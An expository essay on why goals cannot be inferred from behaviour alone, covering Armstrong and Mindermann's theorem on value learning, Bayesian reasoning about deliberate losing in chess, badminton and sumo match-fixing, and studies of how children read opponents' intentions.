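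As far as Alice knows, Bob could hold any of 990 pairs of cards, and only one of them is the two tens. But he has been betting very confidently. Alice can call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold and give up the money already in the pot.

She may judge Bob's hand by the odds and expect to win, or by his manner and expect to lose. She may want Bob's money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to lose to him, because she thinks a big win would flatter him and put him in a good mood.

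| | Alice wants Bob's money | Alice wants Bob in a good mood |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks her hand is better | Call | Fold |
| She thinks Bob's hand is better | Fold | Call |

Alice's call makes sense if she wants to make money and trusts the odds, or if she admires Bob, trusts his confidence and wants to lose. The call rules out the other two combinations of belief and aim, but it doesn't show which of the first two is hers. An observer who knew either her belief or her aim could read the other from the table.

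Alice's beliefs are part of her planner because they help turn what she wants into what she does. The poker hand is therefore another case in which two planner-reward pairs produce the same action, but here both pairs describe ordinary people. If Alice is trying to please Bob, she is calling in order to lose, and she will succeed only if he has the tens.

Watching Alice for longer may not reveal what she wants. If she wanted to charm Bob, she might have played hard for his money all evening because she thought he would enjoy a final victory more against a worthy opponent. If she mainly wanted money, she might still flirt with him afterwards as a consolation. Giving her more options, such as raising the bet, would distinguish between some explanations but introduce others, because she could then have beliefs about how Bob would respond to a raise.

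Asking her may not work either. People have good reasons to hide whom they are attracted to and how they read a poker hand. Even an honest answer is more behaviour that the observer has to interpret. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, compares the problem to hearing a dishonest politician's speech, which listeners shouldn't take as a straightforward report of the politician's beliefs. To tell an honest answer from a tactical one, the observer needs some idea of what the speaker wants.

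The example is persuasive about one hand of poker but less so about Alice's whole life. Armstrong and Mindermann admit in a footnote that in practice we could tell what she wanted by watching her in other circumstances, such as when she knew what Bob was holding. If she called with a hand she knew to be worse, greed would be a poor explanation. Armstrong's follow-up, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, also grants that the uncertainty does not really persist. But the footnote adds that people who interpret Alice this way already rely on many assumptions about how humans behave, such as that she is not perverse.

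More evidence would probably resolve the ambiguity in the poker hand, which arises even with ordinary planners. The theorem's ambiguity remains even with all the evidence, but only because the theorem allows planners that no sensible person would consider.

### Objections and replies

#### Perverse planners are absurd

A perverse Kasparov who wanted to lose would have made the same moves as the real one, so the moves cannot rule him out. Nobody in this debate believes that Kasparov was perverse, and a critic may fairly ask why an observer should have to rule it out. But people dismiss the idea because they already assume that others are at least roughly rational. That assumption is surely correct, but it does not come from the games, and a machine that had only the games would not have it.

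A programmer also cannot solve the problem by banning the three degenerate pairs by name, because hybrids that use one pair in some situations and a different pair in others would remain. A general ban would need a definition of roughly rational behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann think a formal definition of the reasonable pair would probably solve the whole problem.

#### The goal is obvious near the end of a game

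A player who is one move from checkmate is unlikely to miss it by mistake, so if a strong player declines the mate, surely we learn something.

A version of this exchange took place under *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier and less formal statement of the theorem. One reader imagined a tournament of chess programs with undisclosed preferences. One program might prefer capturing a rook and being checkmated to drawing without capturing one. The reader expected that a good program could often guess an opponent's preferences from its early moves. Armstrong replied by asking whether a program that always keeps its bishops aims to keep them, or aims to win but overrates bishops because of a programming fault.

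The reader then conceded much of the point, saying that even when a program could win, lose or take a piece it might prefer on its next move, an observer "could argue it was just a mistake".

Few people would accept that excuse from a grandmaster, but they would be relying on the grandmaster's competence, which means being good at getting what one wants. A long record of wins shows competence only if the player wanted to win those games. If the player was trying to lose them, the same record shows remarkable incompetence. The observer therefore needs a view about the player's goals before treating the record as evidence of skill.

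The same reader proposed a modest solution. Suppose someone repeatedly has to choose between eating a cupcake and a cricket. At first they sometimes eat the cricket and cry, but by the fiftieth time they reliably eat the cupcake and smile. If people tend to get better at obtaining what they want, the change in their choices shows a preference for cupcakes. By the same reasoning, a capable parent who still leaves the same trick open after fifty games probably does so on purpose. This rule seems sensible and does not require perfect rationality, but it relies on an assumption about how people plan. Someone who preferred crickets and got steadily worse at choosing them would make the same fifty choices.

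#### Brain data could decide

The theorem concerns behaviour, so an observer might learn more by examining how Alice makes her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann partly agree. They write out two short programs that Alice might be following. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who could read her program would know whether she wanted the money.

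But anyone reading the program has to know that a quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning, and a brain has no labels. Philosophers and computer scientists call this the *symbol grounding* problem, the problem of what connects an internal symbol with the thing it stands for.

Knowing exactly how a player works may also not be enough to tell us what the player wants. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a simple device, H, which keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then keeps pressing another button until the outsider presses the switch again. We could say that H wants to press the first button and the switch overrides that desire, as coercive brain surgery might. Or we could say that H wants to press the second button and the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation to press the first, or that the switch changes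 which button H enjoys. Knowing everything about how H works does not tell us which description is right.

A reader objected that H has no more preferences than a retractable pen does. That may well be true of H. Armstrong replied that many values people have not examined closely behave in much the same way, shifting under influences that may or may not matter to what the person really values.

Even so, brain data are probably more informative than moves. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* considers a case in which Alice plays badly at a game that requires her to model how Bob thinks. If part of her mental machinery is clearly a model of Bob, though a poor one, we can say that she is trying and failing rather than failing deliberately. Brain scans might help by showing how a person handles particular concepts. In the discussion of the *Figuring out what Alice wants* post, Armstrong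 also argues that neuroscience can help identify the judgements of better and worse that people make when they imagine a situation. Treating those judgements as the person's goals is still an assumption, but it is plausible and far easier to defend than a guess from behaviour alone.

#### Evolution could decide

Human minds evolved, and natural selection does not favour creatures that reliably defeat their own purposes. Some researchers explain apparent biases as efficient uses of limited brainpower in the surroundings where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that an observer could in theory use this to work out which planners to expect.

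Their two reservations are that the work would be extremely difficult in practice and that it would assume human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false. Couples who use contraception, for example, are not mistaken about what they want, although in evolutionary terms they might seem to be. Evolutionary history does make perverse planners very unlikely, provided the observer assumes that people want things at least loosely connected with survival. It is much weaker evidence about whether a particular parent wants to lose a particular game.

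### What a normative assumption is

Each of these replies relies on an assumption that the observer has to supply. Armstrong defines a *normative assumption* as one about a person's preferences, beliefs or biases that observation cannot fully establish. Such assumptions need not be moral views. Two examples are "people are at least weakly rational" and "a champion who overlooks a mate in a title match has made a mistake".

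Armstrong and Mindermann connect the theorem with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. In their version, behaviour is what is, and the person's reward function takes the place of what ought to be. The extra premise can take the form of probabilities. To say how likely a policy π is for someone with reward function R, the observer needs the sum

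P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

taken over all planners p. The term P(π | R, p) is the probability of the policy given both the goal and the planner, and P(p) is the probability of the planner before any observation. Without some figure for P(p), the sum has no value. In the chess position, an observer cannot say how likely the losing move is from a player who wants to win without some idea of how common fallible players are, and how common perverse ones are.

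Economists have long used a very strong assumption of this kind. Under the theory of *revealed preference*, which Paul Samuelson developed in the 1940s, they treat people's choices as rational and infer their preferences from them. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approximation often acceptable, but they point out that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AI researchers who learn preferences from behaviour often adopt this tradition without questioning it. Boltzmann rationality is a weaker assumption, but it fails when people make systematic errors.

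People evidently have better assumptions than these, because they judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

### What follows in practice

The theorem shows that a machine that assumes nothing about human rationality cannot work out what people want by watching them, however much data or intelligence it has. The simplicity result shows that a general preference for short explanations will not solve this problem either, at least in any reasonable language.

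The theorem is compatible with people having goals and with others knowing what they are. It also leaves open the possibility that the missing assumptions are few and easy to find. Armstrong and Mindermann say that existing IRL methods can work well on well-specified problems, and they hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will suffice to infer the rest. Armstrong later complained that readers tended to treat the result as either irrelevant or a form of radical scepticism, and he rejects both readings.

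How much trouble the theorem causes depends on how much a machine can learn from a small start. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, people label a few examples of goals and biases, and the machine generalises correctly from them. It can then make sense of the huge amount that people have written about their own motives. (Language models are one possible route to this.)

In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, goals and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate. He argues that anchoring, for example, is formally very close to a matter of taste. A machine might then sort the labelled examples correctly but get new ones badly wrong, and making it more intelligent would not help, because the categories have no clear boundaries. His argument does not establish which scenario is true. Adults interpret each other easily, which is some reason for optimism, but a weaker one than it seems,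 because many tasks that people find easy have proved very hard to program.

Developers cannot wait for the answer, so they build in assumptions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the theorem among the reasons why demonstrations do not reliably identify a reward function, and recommends also asking people questions. People's answers need interpreting too. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, state that anyone who learns a reward function from human feedback has to assume a model of human preferences, whether or not they say so. They also tested whether they could influence people to express their preferences in a way that fits the assumed model.

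An observer of chess also needs a model. It would have to include estimates of how often a champion playing for a large prize wants to lose and how often a parent playing a small child does.

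## How context changes the best explanation of a bad move

An observer who has estimates of how often players want to lose can combine them with the evidence of a move by using *Bayes' rule*. The observer starts with a probability for each explanation, called the *prior*, and ends with a new one that takes the move into account, called the *posterior*. With two competing explanations, the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

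odds of wanting to lose, after the move = odds before the move × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability that a player who wants to lose would make the move, divided by the probability that a player who wants to win would make it. It measures how strongly the move supports one explanation over the other.

### One weak move in two games

Suppose a strong player makes a weak move, and the observer considers only two explanations: the player wants to win and erred, or the player wants to lose. The chess probabilities below are made up for illustration.

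A strong player who wants to win makes a weak move in such a position one time in ten, while one who wants to lose does so six times in ten and plays well the rest of the time so that the loss won't look deliberate. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.1, or 6. The observer also believes that one player in 1,000 wants to lose a prize match, and that seven parents in ten want to lose when they play a small child at home. In 10,000 games of each kind, the observer should expect the following.

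| | Prize match | Game at home |
|---|---|---|
| Players who want to lose | 10 | 7,000 |
| Weak moves they make | 6 | 4,200 |
| Players who want to win | 9,990 | 3,000 |
| Weak moves they make | 999 | 300 |
| Share of weak moves that come from players who want to lose | 6 in 1,005, or about 0.6% | 4,200 in 4,500, or about 93% |

The move is equally strong evidence in both games, since it multiplies the odds by six. In the match it turns odds of 1 to 999 into 6 to 999, and at home it turns 7 to 3 into 42 to 3. Two observers could agree about everything on the board and still reach opposite conclusions because they know different things about the occasion.

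The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact priors. With a likelihood ratio of 6, a weak move makes deliberate losing the better explanation whenever its prior probability is above one in seven. Most people would put the prior far below that for a prize match and well above it for a parent encouraging a small child.

The likelihoods matter too. For a champion's blunder, the Boltzmann formula gave a likelihood ratio of about 400 to 1 in favour of wanting to lose. With a prior of one in 1,000, a single blunder would imply a 29 per cent chance that Kasparov wanted to lose to Deep Blue, which few people would accept. The formula probably underestimates how often champions make large errors, given that Kasparov resigned a game he could have drawn.

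### Four weak moves

Four such moves would multiply the odds by 6 four times, or by 1,296 in total. In the prize match, the odds would rise from 1:999 to about 1.3:1, and the observer would think it 56 per cent likely that the champion was trying to lose.

This calculation leaves out the good moves, which are evidence that the champion wants to win. A player who wants to lose makes a good move with probability 0.4, compared with 0.9 for a player who wants to win, so each good move cuts the odds that the champion wants to lose by more than half. If the champion made four good moves as well as the four weak ones, the probability of wanting to lose would be about 5 per cent.

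A more serious fault is that multiplying the ratios assumes the moves are independent once the observer knows what the player wants. In chess, one weak move usually makes another more likely even when the player's goal is known. A player who misjudges a position may play several moves that depend on the misjudgement, and tiredness or illness can spoil a whole game.

Suppose a champion who wants to win has a bad day one time in ten. On a bad day 55 per cent of the champion's moves are weak, and on other days 5 per cent are. The average is still one weak move in ten, but the chance of four weak moves in a row rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 92 in 10,000. The chance is 1,296 in 10,000 for a player who wants to lose. So the likelihood ratio falls from 1,296 to about 14, and the probability that the champion wants to lose falls from 56 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

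A fifth or sixth weak move would add very little evidence that the champion is trying to lose. By then the observer knows that a champion who wants to win must be having a bad day, and a player having a bad day makes weak moves nearly as often as one who is trying to lose.

### Where the errors fall

The observer can learn more from where the errors occur than from how many there are. For example, the observer might study ten positions from games between a parent and a child. In five, a weak move would allow a reply that the child can find, such as capturing an undefended piece. In the other five, only a much stronger player could exploit a weak move.

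A parent who makes only accidental mistakes plays a bad move 20 per cent of the time in all ten positions. A parent who is losing on purpose plays one 80 per cent of the time in the first five positions, where it can help the child, and 20 per cent of the time in the other five, where it can't. Suppose a parent plays four bad moves in the first five positions and one in the other five.

Both kinds of parent behave alike in the last five positions, so these don't favour either explanation. For the first five, the ratio is

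(0.8⁴ × 0.2) ÷ (0.2⁴ × 0.8) = 64

The errors favour deliberate losing by 64 to 1. If the parent had instead made one error where the child could profit and four where she couldn't, the errors would have favoured honest fallibility by 64 to 1, even though the total is five in ten either way.

An observer who started undecided would now be 98 per cent sure that the parent was losing on purpose. An observer who saw the same pattern in the prize match, with an opponent who could exploit only the first five errors, would still put the chance at 6 per cent.

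This reasoning assumes that players who want to win err equally often in every position. But a player who wants to win might err 80 per cent of the time in the first five positions, where the child can profit, and 20 per cent of the time in the rest. This player would be as likely as the deliberate loser to make any given sequence of moves, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the observer's odds would not change.

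Such a player could be an expert who looks for an opponent's deep ideas but never checks for simple ones, and so leaves exactly these tricks open. If the observer starts out thinking that such experts are ten times as common as deliberate losers, they will remain ten times as likely however many positions the observer sees. The observer can reject this explanation only by assuming something about how people make mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that behaviour cannot supply this kind of assumption.

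### Other signs of intent

Other signs are also more probable under one explanation than the other. A player who leaves a piece undefended by mistake and then notices will usually protect it on the next turn if the opponent has missed the chance to take it. Armstrong had a reason to leave the trick in place or offer another. A player who never noticed the danger will also leave the piece undefended, so this sign is useful only if the player has clearly seen the threat.

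How long someone continues a mistaken course of action helps show what kind of mistake they made. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of somebody who leaves home without their keys. An observer may think the person made a slip if they turn back after one step, but if they get as far as the bus stop, they probably failed to plan ahead. The paper's model uses Bayes' rule to infer goals and allows for three kinds of mistake: the agent may confuse the goal with a similar one, think too few steps ahead, or carry out an action it didn't intend.

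One experiment compared this model's inferences with the judgements of 18 people, who watched a figure move through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some of the gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one sequence, the figure used its key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and got stuck at the second. As soon as the first door opened, people concluded that the figure wanted the red gem, although they could see that it would never get there. The new model's inference matched theirs. Under a Boltzmann model, the yellow gem became more probable because it was the only one that the figure could still reach without a key. That model mistook a failure to plan for evidence of a different goal, much as a naive observer might decide from Kasparov's blunder that he wanted to lose.

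Over all 16 sequences, the new model's estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with the average human judgement, where 1 is perfect agreement. Simpler models did slightly better on the sequences with slips, but much worse on those with failures of planning. Like the chess calculations, the new model needs a list of possible goals and a prior for each. Alanqary and colleagues took these as given and did not study how people come up with them. To use the model on Armstrong's games, somebody would first have to add "wants to lose" to the list.

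Some signs of deliberate losing appear only over many games. According to a legend in Sumo Fan Magazine's *Yaocho timeline*, a grocer in old Tokyo often played the board game shogi with the elders of the sumo world. He was a fine player, yet he and the elders always seemed to win about equally often, and people concluded that he was losing some games to stay on good terms with them. *Yaocho*, a word for the grocer, came to mean match-fixing of any kind. Any single game might not have looked suspicious, but his overall record was too even for a player that good. Keeping his customers' goodwill also gave him a reason to lose.

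### Goals, effort and beliefs

So far, context has changed only the prior, meaning the observer's view of which goals are likely. Context also affects how well people play for a given goal.

A parent playing at home may want to win but be distracted by cooking dinner. If such a parent makes weak moves 30 per cent of the time instead of 10, a weak move only doubles the odds that the parent is losing on purpose, and the probability rises from 70 per cent to 82 rather than 93. If the parent is so distracted that 60 per cent of moves are weak, a weak move is no evidence of deliberate losing, and the probability stays at 70 per cent.

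A large prize, by contrast, increases effort. If it makes a champion concentrate so hard that only 5 per cent of moves are weak, the probability that a champion who makes one weak move wants to lose doubles to 1.2 per cent. High stakes therefore make the champion less likely to want to lose, but also less likely to make an honest mistake. With these figures the first effect is far larger. Nerves may cancel the benefit of extra effort, in which case a weak move in a big match is no more suspicious than one in a small match.

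Context also affects what players believe. A parent who thinks their child is ready to spot a simple trick may leave one open. If the parent is mistaken, they may win a game they meant to lose. Kasparov's resignation in the second game also came from a mistaken belief. If a player who knew about the draw had resigned, the resignation would need a different explanation.

One fact can have all three effects. Playing against a small child makes a parent more likely to want to lose and less likely to try hard, and it changes which tricks the parent expects the opponent to see. An observer who puts all of this into the prior over the parent's goals will overestimate how much a weak move shows about intent, because some parents who play badly against small children just aren't concentrating.

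### When high stakes are a reason to lose

High stakes are not a reliable sign that someone wants to win, although the prize match suggests they are. There are counterexamples in badminton, sumo and one of Kasparov's own exhibitions.

#### Badminton at the 2012 Olympics

Four women's badminton pairs played their last group matches at the London Olympics on the evening of 31 July 2012. All four had already qualified for the knockout rounds, and all were later accused of wanting to lose. According to the BBC's *Olympics badminton* (2012), the players made a series of basic errors. When China's Yu Yang and Wang Xiaoli faced the South Koreans Jung Kyung-eun and Kim Ha-na, no rally in the first game lasted more than four shots. The crowd jeered, and the referee came onto the court to warn the players.

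Yu and Wang had a reason to lose because of the draw. Another Chinese pair, Tian Qing and Zhao Yunlei, had lost a match that morning and finished second in their group. Whoever won the evening match would be on course to meet them, but if Yu and Wang lost, the two Chinese pairs could meet only in the final. Had Tian and Zhao won in the morning, they would have gone into the other half of the draw, and Yu and Wang would have needed to win to avoid them. The morning result therefore determined whether Yu and Wang were better off winning or losing, although the players and the medals were the same either way.

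Jung and Kim won 21–14, 21–11. If the accusation against them was correct, they tried to lose an Olympic match and failed. Russell thought this kind of story was ridiculous when applied to Kasparov, but it is less strange when both sides want to lose, because one of them has to win.

Yu said instead that the Chinese pair had already qualified and wanted to save energy for the knockout rounds, which would be low effort rather than a deliberate loss. Short rallies fit both explanations, since hitting the shuttlecock into the net ends a rally quickly. An easy chance to win a point is a better test. Missing it ends the rally no faster than taking it, so a miss suggests that the pair wanted to lose rather than just rest.

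The Badminton World Federation did not have to choose between these explanations when it disqualified all four pairs. Its announcement, *London 2012* (2012), gives the first charge as "not using one's best efforts to win a match", which would also apply to a pair that was only resting. The second charge was conduct abusive or detrimental to the sport.

In the other match, South Korea's Ha Jung-eun and Kim Min-jung played an Indonesian pair, and the draw gave the Koreans reasons to avoid both winning and losing. The winners would play Yu and Wang, but if Ha and Kim lost, they would meet the other South Korean pair. Ha and Kim lost the first game and won the next two. An observer who knew only that an Olympic medal was at stake could not tell from the score which result they preferred.

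#### The eighth win in sumo

Sumo provides better evidence, because researchers can compare thousands of bouts. The economists Duggan and Levitt examined more than 32,000 of them in their 2002 paper, *Winning Isn't Everything*. The bouts took place between January 1989 and January 2000 and involved 281 wrestlers in Japan's top ranks. Each wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament. Those who win eight or more are sure to rise in the rankings, which determine their pay and privileges, and those who win fewer fall. An ordinary win is worth about three places, but the eighth is worth about 11. Duggan and Levitt roughly estimated that each place was worth $3,000 a year.

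If every bout were a coin toss, 19.6 per cent of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and 19.6 per cent with eight. The actual figures were 12.2 and 26.0 per cent. On the last day, wrestlers who still needed their eighth win beat opponents who did not about 25 percentage points more often than expected. The excess was about 15 points one day earlier and 11 points two days earlier. The researchers could detect no excess on the eleventh day.

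A wrestler who needs a win may simply try harder, so these figures alone do not show that anybody lost on purpose. Duggan and Levitt therefore looked for patterns that extra effort would not explain:

- The next time the same two wrestlers met, the one who had needed the win did about 7 points worse than expected. This sudden drop followed only bouts that he had won, and by the second rematch the results were back to normal.
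- In three tournaments that took place during press coverage of match-fixing, the excess disappeared.
- It also disappeared when the opponent was in the running for one of the prizes for a strong record.
- Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two from the corrupt list met, the one who needed the win won 26 points more often than usual. In bouts that involved a clean wrestler, the need for a win made no detectable difference.

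The rematches are the strongest evidence. Extra effort might explain why a wrestler wins when he needs to, but not why he does badly the next time he faces the same opponent, and only if he won the earlier bout. The rematches suggest that wrestlers repaid a thrown bout by throwing one in return. The prize result is weaker evidence, because an opponent chasing a prize will also try harder. Losing out of kindness would also be deliberate, but Duggan and Levitt thought it unlikely because a loss cost the opponent about $10,000.

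These results allow a calculation like the one for chess, using figures from real bouts. If thrown bouts account for the whole excess, half the last-day bouts between a wrestler who needed the eighth win and one who didn't were fixed. The wrestler who needed the win won all of those and half of the honest ones, or 75 per cent in total. So when he won, the chance that his opponent had lost on purpose was 50 out of 75, or two-thirds. An observer could work this out from the date and the two men's records without seeing the bout. But it is an average, and the chance would be much lower if the loser was on the list of clean wrestlers.

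Hori and Iwamoto, in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, extended the study to 390,000 bouts, up to July 2012. They found that, for wrestlers below the star ranks, the excess was generally less than half as large after 2000. In February 2011 a police investigation uncovered phone messages about fixing bouts, and Hori and Iwamoto could no longer detect any excess in the tournaments that followed. Wrestlers still needed eight wins and had as much reason as before to try hard for the last of them, so extra effort is a poor explanation of the earlier pattern. However, the data after the scandal cover little more than a year, and the researchers point out that wrestlers may only have become better at hiding the practice.

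The messages show how well a player can hide that he is losing on purpose. According to CBS News' *Sumo Tripped Up By Bout-fixing Scandal*, one wrestler reportedly described in detail how he would attack and how he wanted his opponent to fall. A spectator would have seen an attack and a fall, as in an honest bout. Signs of intent are least reliable when the player expects somebody to look for them, as when a parent loses to a child on purpose and doesn't want the child to notice.

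#### A computer called Kasparov

In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls an exhibition in Hamburg in 1985 where he played 32 chess computers at once. Eight were Kasparov-branded models made by the electronics firm Saitek. When he realised he was getting into trouble against one of these, he thought that if it won or even drew, people would quickly conclude that he had thrown the game to get publicity for the company. He tried harder, tricked the machine with a sacrifice it should have refused, and won all 32 games.

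The brand name gave spectators a reason to suspect Kasparov that they did not have in the other 24 games. Suppose a spectator put the chance that he would throw a game against one of his own machines at 5 per cent. With the likelihoods from the prize match, one weak move would raise this to 24 per cent. But the same suspicion gave Kasparov a stronger reason to win, because a loss would have damaged his reputation for honesty as well as his score. Although a loss could have been profitable, the spectator would have been wrong to suspect that Kasparov wanted one.

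This may also partly explain why the excess in sumo disappeared during press coverage. A loss that people would otherwise have ignored harms the wrestler once they are likely to call it deliberate.

### What each result is worth to the player

High stakes show that the player has a reason to care about the result. To find out which result the player wants, the observer has to consider what each one, including its consequences, is worth to that player.

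Hori and Iwamoto make this precise for sumo. Let W be what a wrestler gains by winning a bout and L what he loses by losing it, so W + L is the difference between the two results for him. Let q be his estimate of his chance of winning an honest bout. Their model also includes injuries, punishment and the cost of arranging a deal, but the main idea is clear without them.

A wrestler who buys a certain win avoids the risk of losing, which is worth (1 − q)(W + L) to him. An opponent who agrees to lose gives up the chance of winning, which costs him q(W + L), with his own values of q, W and L. If i is the buyer and j is the seller, they can agree on a price that benefits both when

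(1 − qᵢ)(Wᵢ + Lᵢ) > qⱼ(Wⱼ + Lⱼ)

Suppose two evenly matched wrestlers meet on the last day, one with seven wins and the other with more than eight. By Duggan and Levitt's figures, W + L is about 11 ranking places for the first and 3 for the second. The first would pay up to 5.5 places' worth for a certain win, and the second would accept anything above 1.5 to lose. At $3,000 a place, any price between $4,500 and $16,500 would suit them both. If both had seven wins, each side of the inequality would be 5.5, so they would gain nothing from a deal, even though more would depend on the bout. Duggan and Levitt found no sign of repayment after bouts in which both men needed the win.

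The model includes beliefs as well as values. If each wrestler is pessimistic about his own chances, the buyer will pay more and the seller will ask for less, so they may agree on a deal that two confident wrestlers would refuse.

A difference in what the result is worth to each wrestler may not be enough to make one lose on purpose. For wrestlers in the lower divisions, who are still in training, the fourth win also matters more than the others, but Hori and Iwamoto found no excess of fourth wins there in any period. Most of these bouts are between men with the same record. The wrestlers also have little money and are unlikely to meet again in the next tournament, so they have few ways to repay a favour. An observer who looked only at the value of the fourth win would wrongly suspect them. The result is also further evidence that need alone doesn't make wrestlers win, because trainees who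 need a fourth win have the same reason to try hard.

The rule gives the usual answer for Kasparov in 1997. He lost $300,000 and some of his standing when Deep Blue beat him, and nobody has identified anything he stood to gain from losing. Armstrong valued winning very little and losing more, but mainly if his daughter earned the win, so the observer has to value at least three results: he wins, she earns a win, or she wins without earning it.

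The rule is still subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Saying that the eighth win is worth 11 places to a wrestler assumes that he wants to rise in the rankings, and the bouts would fit other goals if the observer allowed strange enough planners. But the rule replaces a question about one game, on which observers may disagree, with one about what people generally want, on which they mostly agree. Few would deny that wrestlers want rank and money, and economists can put an approximate price on a place in the rankings. A child's confidence has no such price, so an observer of Armstrong's games would have to estimate its value to Armstrong from what they knew about parents.

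## How children and adults read an opponent's intentions

An observer would have to guess how much Armstrong valued his daughter's confidence, but people make such guesses every day and rarely notice. Much of the evidence on how they learn to do this comes from children, who seem to acquire the ability in stages. A child may first learn the rules of a game, then understand that the other player wants to win, and only later suspect that the other player is letting them win.

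### A puppet that gave away its chances

Schmidt and colleagues tested whether young children expect an opponent to try to win. They recruited 24 three-year-olds and 24 five-year-olds from day-care centres in a German city. Each child played for stickers against Max, a hand puppet about a metre tall. The child and the puppet each had a tower of eight foam disks, and a third tower was neutral. Players rolled a die that showed only 1 or 2, then took that many disks from the neutral tower or from the opponent's. Whoever built the higher tower won the stickers.

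In the main part of the experiment, Max took four turns, and the experimenter looked away each time so that the child could step in. On two turns Max tried to win by moving two disks from the child's tower to his own. On the other two he helped the child by moving two disks from the neutral tower to hers. He made each kind of move once after rolling a 2, which allowed him to move two disks, and once after rolling a 1, which made moving two against the rules.

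The researchers separated complaints about the rules ("You may only take one disk!") from complaints about Max's choice of tower. They divided the second group into complaints children made for their own sake, for instance when Max took their disks, and complaints they made for Max's sake, telling him to put the disks on his own tower. The table gives the share of children who made each kind of complaint about the choice of tower.

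| What Max did | For Max's sake, age 3 | For Max's sake, age 5 | For their own sake, age 3 | For their own sake, age 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the rules, tried to win | 0% | 4% | 17% | 8% |
| Kept the rules, helped the child | 25% | 33% | 8% | 8% |
| Broke the rules, tried to win | 0% | 0% | 17% | 8% |
| Broke the rules, helped the child | 8% | 46% | 8% | 4% |

When Max followed the rules, children of both ages complained about his choice of tower more often if he was helping them. The odds of a complaint were about seven times as high, though with so few children the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 32. Six three-year-olds and eight five-year-olds urged Max to look after his own tower, even though they risked losing the stickers if he did.

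Three-year-olds and five-year-olds reacted differently when Max broke the rules. If he was trying to win, five-year-olds complained mainly about the broken rule. If he was helping them, they complained more about the help, and 11 of the 24 did so for his sake, compared with only two three-year-olds. The younger children complained about the broken rule more often when it worked in their favour than when it worked against them. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that three-year-olds can attend to either the rules of a competitive game or what the players are trying to do, but not both at once.

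A child who cared only about the stickers should have been delighted to play against someone who wasn't trying to win. Some children evidently wanted a real opponent, and the researchers conclude that even preschoolers think players ought to try to win. But even in the condition that drew the most complaints for Max's sake, more than half of the five-year-olds made none. These children may have been shy, may not have noticed, or may have been happy to accept the disks.

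The complaints also don't show what the children thought Max wanted. Before the game, he had said he wanted to win the stickers. During the warm-up, he had tried to draw with his pencil upside down so that the children would learn that he made mistakes and that they could correct him. A child who then told him to put the disks on his own tower may have thought that he was trying to lose and shouldn't, or that he wanted to win and had mixed up the towers.

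After that introduction, the second reading seems at least as likely. If it is right, the children assumed that a move that helped Max's opponent was a mistake, much as most people would if Kasparov had made it. The experiment gives good evidence that children expect opponents to try to win, but much weaker evidence that they can recognise an opponent who is trying to lose. It would have tested that ability better if Max had told some of the children beforehand that he wanted them to have the stickers.

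### Wanting opposite results

It is easier for a child to expect Max to build his own tower than to understand that his success would be the child's failure. In *Competition as rational action* (2013), Priewasser, Roessler and Perner argue that young children do not yet understand the second point. They tested 71 kindergarten children aged three to five with a competitive dice game. According to *The practical other*, a later discussion of the experiment, three children took turns throwing dice and collecting beads, and the first to fill her stack won. A player could take beads from a common supply or poach them from another player's stack.

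Poaching a bead from a rival's stack is a stronger move than taking one from the common supply. It puts the player two beads further ahead instead of one, because the rival also loses a bead. Yet according to Schmidt and colleagues, the children poached in only 26 per cent of their moves in this game.

The researchers also gave the children a *false-belief* test. In the usual version, a child sees somebody put an object in one place and leave the room. Somebody else then moves it, and the child has to say where the first person will look. Children generally begin to pass at about four. University of Warwick's *will to win*, a news release about the research, reports that very few of the children who failed the test showed any tendency to poach. They did not retaliate when other players poached from them, either. The release treats the lack of retaliation as especially significant, because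 a child who understood why another player was taking her beads would be expected to respond in kind at least occasionally.

Perner and Roessler think that young children explain actions by what is worth doing and how to bring it about, without considering anybody's point of view. They therefore predicted that children would come to understand conflicting goals at about the same age as false beliefs, whereas many psychologists have held that children understand what people want well before they understand what people believe. The dice game tested this prediction by comparing children's poaching with their performance on a false-belief test. The results fit the prediction but do not show that one ability produces the other. The Warwick release adds that the age of four is not a hard rule.

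According to Proft et al. (2021), a child with this early understanding could grasp that people have different preferences. But she could not make sense of a person who wanted something that she herself did not think desirable, or of two people whose desires could not both come true, such as chess players who each want to win.

If Perner and Roessler are right, it is easy to hide a deliberate loss from a very young child, because she does not yet expect her opponent to try to stop her winning. A three-year-old who sees her own victory simply as the good outcome will think a father who helps her win is acting sensibly. She can find his play strange only once she realises that he would normally want to win himself.

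This account does not easily explain the six three-year-olds who told Max to build his own tower. To reconcile the findings, Schmidt and colleagues suggest that three-year-olds may see a game as taking turns, with each player following the rules and pursuing an aim, without realising that the aims are opposed. A child could then scold Max for neglecting his tower and still not realise that she would lose if he took her advice. The question remains open because Schmidt and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that three-year-olds do understand incompatible desires in a simple game.

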